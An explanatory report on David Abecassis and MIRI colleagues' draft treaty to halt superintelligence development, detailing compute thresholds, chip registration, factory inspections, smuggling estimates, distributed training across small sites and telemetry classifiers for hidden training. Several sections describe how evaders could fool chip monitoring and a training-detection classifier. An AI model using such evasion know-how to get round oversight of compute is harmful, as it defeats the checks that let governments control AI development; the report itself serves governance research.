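# David Abecassis on verifying compliance with an international AI development agreement

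## The agreement to be verified and the research behind it

David Abecassis is a researcher on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organization that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He and three co-authors wrote a draft treaty to halt progress toward artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states would join. Much of the draft covers how states that distrust one another could verify compliance.

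According to MIRI, Abecassis earlier studied competition between the United States and China as a scholar in MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, and worked in commercial video game design, where he prototyped strategy games and led the design of *Teamfight Tactics* through its launch. His mentor at MATS, Lisa Thiergart, founded the Technical Governance Team in February 2024.

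The main texts on verification are joint work, so the arguments below belong to the group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists Aaron Scher, Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta as equal contributors. Scher presented an earlier version at a seminar that August, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), and warned that his colleagues had not reviewed the slides and might disagree with parts of them.

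### What the draft limits

The behavior of a modern AI model depends on its parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Training is any process that sets or changes these parameters. Inference runs the finished model without changing them, so writing a better prompt for an existing model does not count as training. Developers usually train a model in two steps, with a long first run (pre-training) followed by shorter runs that adapt the result (post-training).

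The draft's measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Its measure of hardware is speed. One H100, an AI chip from NVIDIA, performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and that rate is one "H100-equivalent." Size divided by speed gives time: a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1,000 such chips about 12 days, and 10,000 chips a little over one day. (These are the authors' figures. They assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and chips that are busy half the time, and the two adjustments roughly cancel.)

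The limits on training are as follows.

| Kind of run | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Any training below those bans | Above 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) | Advance report, approval by inspectors on site, techniques from an approved list only |
| Any training | Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

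The 10^23 FLOP limit addresses models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and many of their developers had released the parameters publicly or would do so. Nobody can recall parameters once they are released, but a government can still stop people from substantially changing the models, because that takes a large amount of computing.

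The Strict Threshold is lower than the amount of computing developers were already using to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP. Abecassis and his co-authors would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing went into it, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. It is also unknown at what scale training becomes dangerous, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives that uncertainty as the reason for setting the thresholds low.

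Low thresholds also leave room for better algorithms. The authors cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a 10^24 run one year after the draft appeared would match a run of about 3×10^24 at the time of writing, so a fixed cap would allow more capable models each year. To counter this, the draft requires states to restrict research that would advance general-purpose AI or weaken verification, and it lets the treaty's technical agency revise the thresholds. In an emergency, the agency's head can make a revision that takes effect immediately and lasts thirty days.

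The draft also contains a second, operational definition of ASI as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that safely, so the draft includes a presumption that any unauthorized AI development over the limits is aimed at ASI. This makes the agreement checkable, at least in principle, because an inspector has to establish the size of a run but not its developer's intent.

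The training limits are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the hardware is, so states must register every set of AI chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a declared facility open to monitoring. Most civilian uses of AI would continue. The technical agency may exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, including training runs above the Strict Threshold if it oversees them.

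### Who governs, and who gets the evidence

Two bodies would run the agreement, the Executive Council and the Coalition Technical Body. The council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the technical body's Director-General. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body would collect states' declarations and coordinate monitoring and inspections, with separate divisions for chip tracking, chip use, research controls and incoming intelligence.

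The authors want nearly every country to join the coalition eventually. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, someone else would reach the same point in perhaps a couple of years. The authors still keep the council small, because a body with few members can change the rules quickly, and because no agreement is viable without these two countries.

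Distrust between the United States and China shapes the rest of the design. Abecassis and his co-authors expect officials in each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, whatever it declares. A government that believes its rival is cheating may decide to cheat as well, even if it agrees that a race to superintelligence has no winner. A false alarm is also dangerous, because the draft agreement allows a state with "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence to sabotage the hardware involved or, as a last resort, bomb it.

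Under the draft agreement, the United States and China each run their own verification effort, built on their existing intelligence services. The authors doubt that either country would rest its security on someone else's analysis, even a neutral inspectorate's, and they point out that an international agency with the necessary intelligence capability would have no precedent. The technical body must give both countries everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, including raw monitoring data and inspection results. A training run above the Monitored Threshold cannot begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing, and either side may refuse.

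Leaving verification to the parties themselves borrows from Cold War practice. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the later START treaties, each party accepted procedures that let the other satisfy itself that the treaty was being followed.

Under this arrangement, American and Chinese intelligence each receive whatever the technical body learns inside the other country's data centers, so secrets are safe only if the body never collects them. The authors ask for narrow collection and list leaks of sensitive information among the plan's risks. Other members of the coalition have no equivalent right to the evidence. The council may share sensitive material with states it invites to its deliberations, but countries it doesn't invite would have to rely on the American and Chinese governments or on their own spies.

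### Earlier research at MIRI

Most of the components are older than the draft. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed how countries might check claims about each other's AI work under three example policy goals. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal 2026 account of that work, describes the goals as tracking the location of AI chips, verifying that those chips are not being used for large-scale training, and certifying the results of tests on AI models.

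For the first goal, inspectors can visit data centers and count the chips, or a chip can exchange signals with several distant servers so that the signal delays show roughly where on Earth it is. The second method would spare states the visits, but a well-resourced attacker could extract the chip's secret key and fake its location. Scher and Thiergart found similar gaps across the field, where many of the ideal technical solutions did not yet exist. They argued that physical access could often substitute for these solutions, and the 2025 draft relies heavily on that claim. It puts inspectors next to the chips because states cannot yet trust data the chips would send remotely.

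A separate argument for focusing on chips comes from deterrence theory. *Refining MAIM*, a single-author MIRI essay, criticizes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which the United States and China each threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects. One suggested trigger for sabotage is fully automated AI research. The essay objects that a foreign government could hardly see when a project had reached that point, and might then have very little time to respond. The proposal's backers reply that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But that is circular, since a state needs the inspections to know when its threat applies. The essay recommends earlier triggers that outsiders can observe, such as advanced chip fabrication or the concentration of computing in data centers. The treaty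 draft places its main controls at about those points.

The closest predecessor is *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a workshop paper from July 2025. In it, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis asked what governments would need to be able to do before they could stop AI development. They named three capacities: restricting training, inference and post-training. Which matters most depends on when the halt comes. If someone has already trained a dangerous model, limits on new training do not address it, so governments have to control what people run.

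The paper then lists 35 interventions and grades each for technological readiness. "High" means no technological hurdle, "medium" means significant work before real-world use, and "low" means no functional prototype exists. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers, espionage, whistleblower channels and keeping track of key researchers all rate high. Gathering chips into declared data centers rates medium, as does defining and banning dangerous research. Location tracking built into the chip rates low. Barnett and colleagues matched the list against five plans for governing AI, three by other writers and two of their own, and concluded that most depended on at least some low-readiness technology. They describe the grades as preliminary best estimates.

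The treaty draft seems designed to start with what already works. Its first line of verification consists almost entirely of measures in the upper two grades of that list. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are built-in reporting and control features, are left for the technical body to develop and phase in. The draft also resembles one of the paper's plans, "Last-minute Wake-up," which combines strict training limits and a research ban with global monitoring of chips. In that plan, though, governments act only after AI has become very advanced and done substantial harm. The treaty is meant to take effect before then, partly because a halt that also had to police inference would be much more invasive.

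The other plan from Abecassis and his co-authors was a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. It would be easy to verify, because advanced chips come from a few dozen large and fragile factories, and rival states can readily confirm that production has stopped. In the draft, they instead let production continue under monitoring, because the chips have valuable and safe uses. They spare existing chips for the same reason, though they concede that a country without chips or a supply chain to make them might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for ASI. With chips in place, the breakout time (the time between a state's decision to break the agreement and its success in building ASI) could be short. Verification is also harder when chips stay in use, because inspectors have to tell permitted from prohibited work on chips that are running.

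The draft also does less to control access to finished models. Barnett and colleagues had judged that most plans would need developers to secure their models' parameters and governments to restrict open release. No article of the treaty covers either. Certified tests of models, the third goal in the 2024 survey, have a smaller role in the draft. The technical body may test models from monitored runs to see whether the thresholds need to change. According to MIRI's 2026 account of the survey, AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, which is a fair reason not to base a treaty on such tests. Mutual kill switches, with which each power could permanently shut off the other's chips, are described only as an option for parties worried about withdrawal.

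The draft treaty mostly adds institutional arrangements to the methods catalogued in the earlier papers. It assigns those methods to particular bodies, sets deadlines, promises asylum to whistleblowers and specifies what happens when a state is caught violating it or wants to leave.

### What the authors do and do not claim

Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient to forestall ASI "if implemented today" (November 2025). They add that advances in AI could weaken it, so delay makes the claim less secure. They present the text as an illustration for negotiators to rewrite, and ask readers to treat its numerical limits "only as guesses" until further study.

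For each article, the authors offer precedents from arms control as evidence that states have managed to adopt similar measures, "not that it will be effective" in this case. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, has 191 parties and a working inspection system, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. The authors think a single failure of that kind with superintelligence would be comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so their treaty would have to work better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its best-known model.

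They acknowledge that governments lack the political will to sign, and that the plan would forgo some benefits of AI, burden industry and give up the American lead. An appendix sketches a gradual route that begins with joint declarations and voluntary transparency between the two powers. They call this route a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

The draft also leaves much of the detail on monitoring to annexes that negotiators would write later. The team has since worked on some of this detail. MIRI's *Research* page lists five papers on verification from May and June 2026. One is about whether developers could escape detection by spreading a training run across many sites, and another describes a complete technical system for checking chip use between parties that have little trust in each other.

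## Counting and locating AI chips

Under the draft treaty, states would find existing AI chips as well as track new ones. Many other plans skip this step. One argument for skipping it is that the chips in use today will soon be a small part of the total. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a data page from a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the doubling time for new computing capacity at nine months. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Ten thousand hidden chips can train the same model whether they are a tenth of the world's stock or a thousandth.

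Asking owners to report their chips voluntarily would also fail, because some would refuse, and even if none did, the United States and China would each doubt the other's count. Inspectors can't check what a chip is doing until they know where it is. Software that reports a chip's location or use does not solve this, because an owner can decline to install it.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the stock at the end of 2025, which makes the chips easier to locate. But percentages are a poor guide here, by the authors' reasoning, because one percent of 15 million is 150,000 H100-equivalents, and those could complete a banned training run in under two hours.

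### Why the limit is 16 chips

The draft registers chips by "covered chip cluster," which is any set of AI chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s or, since a 2026 amendment, more memory than 16 H100s carry (1,280 gigabytes). Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over a network. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would qualify.

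The number 16 comes from the training thresholds. With 8-bit arithmetic and chips busy half the time, 16 H100s perform about 1.6×10^16 useful operations a second. At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long. The other rows below are calculated the same way, and the last column is the paper's target date for registering clusters of each size.

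| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP (approval needed above this) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (banned above this) | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |

The owner of 16 undeclared chips could pass the Monitored Threshold in about a week. The paper accepts this on the grounds that training on that scale probably poses minimal risk. It calls the two-year run needed to reach the Strict Threshold only "somewhat impractical," which seems right, since the wait would deter a company in a hurry more than a patient government.

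Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so almost no private individual would exceed the limit by accident. A much lower limit would start to catch hobbyists and would also be harder to enforce. The authors think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They already consider a limit of 16 challenging, though they say the technical body might have to lower it to 8.

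Better algorithms would require an even lower limit. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, the limit would have to drop from 16 chips to about 5 after one year and below 2 after two to give the same protection. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous. The authors doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

### What states declare

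Article V gives each state 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and send the technical body a register. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. States update it at least every 90 days.

After that, a state must give 14 days' notice of any planned chip transfer, domestic or international, and get the technical body's approval before moving the chips. Inspectors may watch the transfer. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction, and nobody may salvage parts without authorization. Otherwise, a state could write chips off as scrap and repair them elsewhere.

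Owners keep their property, and data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can usually stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added. Clusters below 1,000 would move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a state's chips are in too many places to monitor, the technical body can order the state to merge sites.

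Declarations of this kind have good precedent. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons. But servers are much easier to move than missile silos, which is presumably why the draft has so many rules about transfers.

Sets of chips below the limit can stay outside the system. States must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice anyone assembling a cluster above the limit, but they need not register every chip. Abecassis and his coauthors considered a full registry and decided against it, partly because they expect few other chips to be unaccounted for once states have catalogued the covered clusters.

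### Monitoring chip factories

New chips are easier to count than old ones because few companies can make them. NVIDIA designs the vast majority. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and perhaps two or three of its plants support the process used to make most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need in large amounts.

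Under Article VI, inspectors monitor chips from the manufacture of the memory and the processor through packaging, testing, assembly and sale, until the chip is in a declared facility. Where such monitoring isn't feasible, production of AI chips stops. In a November 2025 post for MIRI on covert projects, Scher wrote that monitoring might involve cameras in the factory and inspectors who count components at successive stages and check that the totals agree. If 1,000 processors go into packaging and 950 finished chips come out, the inspectors should be able to find 50 rejects and see them destroyed.

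Inspectors could easily tell current AI chips from phone chips made by similar processes, since AI chips have far more high-bandwidth memory and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. But they would need to enter the building, because they couldn't determine a chip's function from outside. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, by contrast, inspectors stood at the gates of former missile plants and weighed or x-rayed vehicles big enough to carry a missile. The authors leave the inspection methods for chips to a later annex.

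Taiwan is a further complication because it has the most important chip factories, but its political status makes ordinary membership in the agreement awkward. The paper cites nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan accepts them through a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, even though it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The draft treats chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. Members can normally buy chips from each other, but equipment sales need the consent of both the United States and China. Chips typically last a few years, whereas a state that joined, built factories and then withdrew could supply itself for much longer. States outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor equipment. The Executive Council may also cap the world's annual production so that nobody accumulates a large surplus.

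### Finding chips that nobody declares

An appendix to the draft rates eleven ways of finding chips at cluster sizes from 16 to 100,000. It gives one set of ratings for a government searching its own territory and another for foreign verifiers checking that government's work. The table combines the two sets, leaving out whistleblowers and tracking through chip firmware.

| Method | Government searching at home | Foreign verifiers |
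|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Very useful at all sizes | Very useful at all sizes |
| Sales records | Very useful from 1,000 chips, somewhat useful below | Very useful at all sizes |
| Site inspections | Very useful from 100, somewhat useful at 16 | Same |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful from 10,000, somewhat useful at 1,000 | Same |
| Electricity use | Somewhat useful from 10,000 | Very useful from 10,000 |
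| Interviews and human sources | Very useful from 100, somewhat useful at 16 | Somewhat useful at all sizes |
| Black-market monitoring | Very useful at 16 and 100, somewhat useful at 1,000 | Very useful from 16 to 10,000 |
| Paying owners to hand over or store chips | Very useful at 16 and 100, somewhat useful at 1,000 | Somewhat useful at all sizes |
| Sting operations | Very useful at 16 and 100 | No use |

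Large data centers can be located by their power supply. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 10,000 of them need seven megawatts before cooling. Facilities with hundreds of thousands of chips use as much power as a small city, and the transmission lines that feed them are visible even in public satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible to satellites. A government could still put a data center in a building expected to use a lot of power, such as an aluminum smelter or a desalination plant. The suggested remedy is to visit every one of these plants.

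Outsiders can already do some of this. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the size of a data center in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, using satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures, among other evidence. This is encouraging evidence that outsiders could check the size of a declared site, but weaker evidence that they could find a hidden one, since Huawei was not trying to conceal the data center.

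A cluster of 100 chips draws only 70 kilowatts, so neither satellites nor electricity data help to find it. Investigators can instead compare what manufacturers, server companies and distributors sold with what owners declared, and question the technicians who build and maintain data centers. For small clusters, the authors rate sales records as more useful to foreign verifiers than to domestic authorities, which seems odd because they expect domestic authorities to see complete records and suggest that foreign verifiers might only check samples.

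A more serious difficulty is that the government under suspicion would have to carry out several of the best methods for finding small clusters. Stings, buyback schemes and compulsory reporting should work well against a company or a private hoarder, but they do little if the state is hiding the chips. The authors concede that consolidation may not give enough assurance against a state that sabotages its own search.

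### The timetable

The registration deadlines roughly follow the time each cluster would need to reach the Strict Threshold. A cluster of 1,000 chips that started training when the treaty took effect would need 11.7 days, and its proposed deadline is day 10. A cluster of 100 chips would need 117 days, and its proposed deadline is day 100. Registering the largest clusters first also secures most of the hardware early, because a small number of very large sites hold most of the chips.

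However, the match holds only for the smallest cluster in each group. The day-10 deadline covers everything from 1,000 to 10,000 chips, and a cluster near the top of that range could finish a banned run in a little over a day, leaving time for about eight runs before the deadline. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish one in less than three hours, so even a day-1 deadline is too late. The authors therefore want governments to start tracking every domestic cluster above 1,000 chips before the treaty takes effect, and to send staff to the major data centers on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips.

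The timetable also conflicts with the treaty's text. Article V requires states to locate, inventory and consolidate all covered clusters within 120 days, while the appendix allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips. Part of the gap may arise because reporting is faster than searching, as the appendix requires owners to report every covered cluster by day 100. But Article V makes the state responsible for finding all clusters, including those whose owners don't report them. A government that kept exactly to the appendix could therefore be in breach from day 121. Negotiators would have to pick one timetable, and the authors note that the slower, phased one gives states more chances to hide chips.

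### Smuggled chips and Chinese production

China's chips would be the hardest for American verifiers to count, because many of them arrived illegally. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Scher and his co-authors estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s.

Epoch AI's later *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a somewhat higher estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in all, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese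 gray market by the volume each one handles. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 percent is detected.

Some of these cases show how counting chips could expose a discrepancy. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, but NVIDIA counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the rest went, or that they reached China. Customs data can also expose discrepancies. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Both comparisons show that chips may be missing, but inspectors would still have to find them.

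China could probably locate most of the smuggled chips if it wanted to. Selling them is legal there, and *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors advertising online in 2024. The United States would find it harder to tell whether the resulting register was complete. Epoch AI's estimate spans a range of 1.3 million H100-equivalents, so a register that left out 300,000 chips could still be consistent with American estimates.

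Scher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would escape monitoring, whether hidden beforehand or assembled from hardware such as gaming chips. Working together, 10,000 could complete a banned run in 1.2 days, and 500,000 could do it in about 34 minutes. Scher thinks the leftover chips would probably be too few to be a major concern, but says this is hard to predict. The number should shrink as hidden chips wear out, although Scher knows of no good estimate of how long that takes.

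American investigators cannot use NVIDIA's or TSMC's records to count the chips that China makes itself. They would need access to Chinese factories, and memory makers look like the best place to start. Epoch AI finds that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory has been holding Huawei back, and expects NVIDIA's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of NVIDIA's. That gap matters for commercial competition, but 11 percent of NVIDIA's output would still be a great many chips to leave uncounted. The longer governments wait, the harder the supply chain will be to monitor.

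### Training spread over many small sites

Uncounted chips would be more dangerous if someone could combine them without gathering them in one place. The draft forbids this by counting chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. Enforcing the ban is harder, because an inspector who found one small site would see a legal number of chips, and the owner could deny any link to the others. The authors had relied partly on ordinary internet connections being too slow for serious training.

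Rahman (2026), a colleague of Abecassis at MIRI, tested that assumption in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* with a simulation based on published experiments. Rahman concluded that less than $2 million of hardware, spread over sites too small to register, could exceed the treaty's Strict Threshold. Reaching 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in the European Union's AI Act, would take about $31 million, and reaching 10^26, the threshold in California's law, about $3.8 billion. The larger figures are uncertain because the simulation extrapolates well beyond any published experiment of this kind, but Rahman considers the basic finding robust.

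A hundredfold increase in training compute costs roughly two thousand times as much, which limits the damage somewhat. A run just over 10^24 FLOP would be smaller than those behind many models that existed before the treaty was written, and investigators have a better chance of noticing the large purchases and many staff that more ambitious projects would need. Still, a treaty whose main prohibition costs under $2 million to break can't rely on the 16-chip limit alone. The finding also weakens the case for leaving loose chips unregistered.

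The team responded by adding the memory limit to the definition of a covered cluster. The old definition measured only speed, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, which makes them more useful for this kind of evasion. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced the change in April and said it nearly doubled the cost of evasion and meant evaders would need five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, published in May, puts the added cost at about 50 percent for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The April post says the change "closes" the loophole, but the paper says the limit makes evasion expensive, not impossible.

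Rahman also rated six countermeasures and recommended the first four in this table.

| Countermeasure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
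| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

None of the six measures rates high against a state. The best of them, a registry with location checks, needs features that existing chips lack, so for years it would depend on paperwork and visits. Rahman argues that the recommended measures, together with financial investigation and ordinary intelligence work, would make these operations detectable again. The ratings support that conclusion better for companies and criminal groups than for a government with its own budget and secrecy laws.

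Writers outside MIRI have similar worries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey, warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. The survey also reports Mueller's broader objection that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. The draft treaty avoids that objection only as long as dangerous training needs specialized chips from a handful of factories.

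## Checking what chips are used for inside data centers

An operator can declare all the chips in a data center and still use them to train a banned model. Article VII of the draft therefore requires states to accept continuous on-site monitoring of how chips in declared facilities are used. Companies could keep running existing models, such as the version of ChatGPT in service when the treaty began, so inspectors would have to distinguish that work from large-scale training on the same hardware.

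### Inspectors, instruments and declared work

Scher and colleagues propose combining several kinds of evidence, with the technical body choosing the mix for each site. Inspectors would work inside the data center, backed by tamper-proof cameras. Instruments outside the chips would measure electricity use, heat and network traffic. The operator would declare what the chips were computing, and the technical body would have some of that work rerun to check whether the results matched.

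Governments already accept similar monitoring of nuclear facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors at nuclear sites, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. In a data center, a camera can show that nobody has moved a chip or changed its cables, but not what the chip is computing, so verification depends heavily on the declarations and the reruns.

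If the technical body concludes that its methods can't give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. This rule would let the treaty start before the verification technology is mature. It could also be expensive, because any work that inspectors couldn't check would have to stop.

### Slow links between chips

Article VII also lets the technical body restrict how chips run, and the main example is limiting the speed of the connections between them. When many chips train one model, they have to keep combining their changes to its parameters, which takes very fast connections. In inference, separate groups of chips can answer separate requests and exchange much less data. Slow cables between the groups would therefore allow inference but make large training runs impractical. Cables are also easier to inspect than programs.

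The authors limit this claim to the algorithms of 2025. Rahman's simulation of training across many small sites gives reason for caution, because methods that tolerate slow internet connections should also tolerate slow cables. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* takes a related approach. It proposes tests for compartmentalization, a property that inference naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks. It argues that no data center could pass these tests during a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to pass them.

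### How a permitted training run gets approval

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are legal but need permission. The developer's government first reports the run to the technical body, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. The technical body's staff examine this material under supervision, either at the data center or through a secure system that logs their access. They can refuse permission if they aren't shown enough.

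The American and Chinese inspectors who must consent to the run in writing then check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body maintains. Either side can demand changes. Once the run starts, the developer can make only small modifications that the technical body approved in advance. The technical body may ask for saved copies of the partly trained model, and it can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behavior. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building.

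The list of techniques also helps enforce the research ban, since an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden work. But foreign inspectors would be reading a rival's training code, and the article doesn't require them to give a reason for refusing approval. Either country could therefore hold up the other's commercial projects, though it would risk retaliation. The technical body can reduce such disputes by presuming approval for activities it considers safe.

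### Controls built into the chips

Hardware-enabled mechanisms could eventually replace some inspectors. One kind would report a chip's location through its firmware, the low-level software that runs it. Current AI chips have secure areas that could support this, but the owner would have to install an update. The authors would therefore require, from the treaty's first day, location tracking on any chip that receives a performance or security update. They rate the method only somewhat useful for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, partly because a government could probably defeat the chip's security.

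Other mechanisms would report what a chip is doing. NVIDIA's H100 already has some of the parts needed for this, including secret keys fused into the chip at manufacture, a start-up check for signed firmware, and signed reports that another processor can verify. These features can protect a customer's data from whoever runs the server. For a treaty, they would also have to withstand a government that has physical possession of the chip, and in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated them as still requiring research and development for that purpose.

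Licensing would go further, because a chip would stop working unless several parties kept renewing their approval. A country that left the agreement would gradually lose the use of its chips. Article VII also allows the Executive Council to shut chips down remotely when it can't verify compliance. The council acts by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a shutdown of its own chips. Mutual kill switches, which the authors mention as an option, would remove that veto but give each country a weapon against the other's economy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) urges caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggests requiring several parties to approve its use.

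Scher and colleagues don't rely on these mechanisms yet because current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass the monitoring. Their timetable comes from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Aarne and colleagues considered a capable state that might tamper with its chips but would face major consequences if caught. They estimated that ideal mechanisms for that case would take two to five years to develop, and that less secure ones could be ready in months.

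Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that report, so in late 2025 they still expected development to take another two to five years. The mechanisms would then have to be built into new chips or added to old ones. Aarne and colleagues thought that producing new, secure chips might take four years. Scher and colleagues guess that retrofitting old ones could take one to two years if governments are already tracking them. Adding the development and retrofitting times puts trustworthy remote monitoring between late 2028 and late 2032, if the work had begun at once. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also favors designs that fit existing chips and servers, and suggests starting with a simple claim, the number of FLOP that a training run used, which is the quantity the treaty limits.

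### Detecting training from a chip's readings

In several 2026 papers, MIRI's team tried to do more with today's hardware. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the processor is. The readings don't include the model or its data, but training affects them because it takes more computing than inference. Both run the model forward to produce an output, but training also works backward to calculate how the parameters should change, which takes about twice as much computing as the forward run. Training therefore needs roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

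Rahman and Tajdari recorded the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA chip models, covering training, inference and other work such as physics simulations and video rendering. The researchers then built a classifier, a program that labels each stretch of readings as training or not. It was right 98.2 percent of the time, missing about 1 percent of the training and wrongly flagging about 3 percent of everything else. At that rate, 10,000 chips doing only permitted work would set off about 300 false alarms every 30 seconds. Inspectors would have to look for persistent patterns across many chips rather than treat one alarm as a violation.

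The two researchers also spent five rounds trying to fool their own classifier with 20 families of disguise, retraining it after each round. Against a family it had not seen before, it was right 92.2 percent of the time on average. It did better when training ran on several chips at once, detecting at least 99.6 percent of cases. That is encouraging because large runs need many chips, though the largest test used only eight. It did worst against an evader who had studied an earlier version of the classifier, detecting between 43 and 87 percent of the new disguises. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario for governance, but it may be closer to the normal case under a treaty, since both governments could insist on examining the software.

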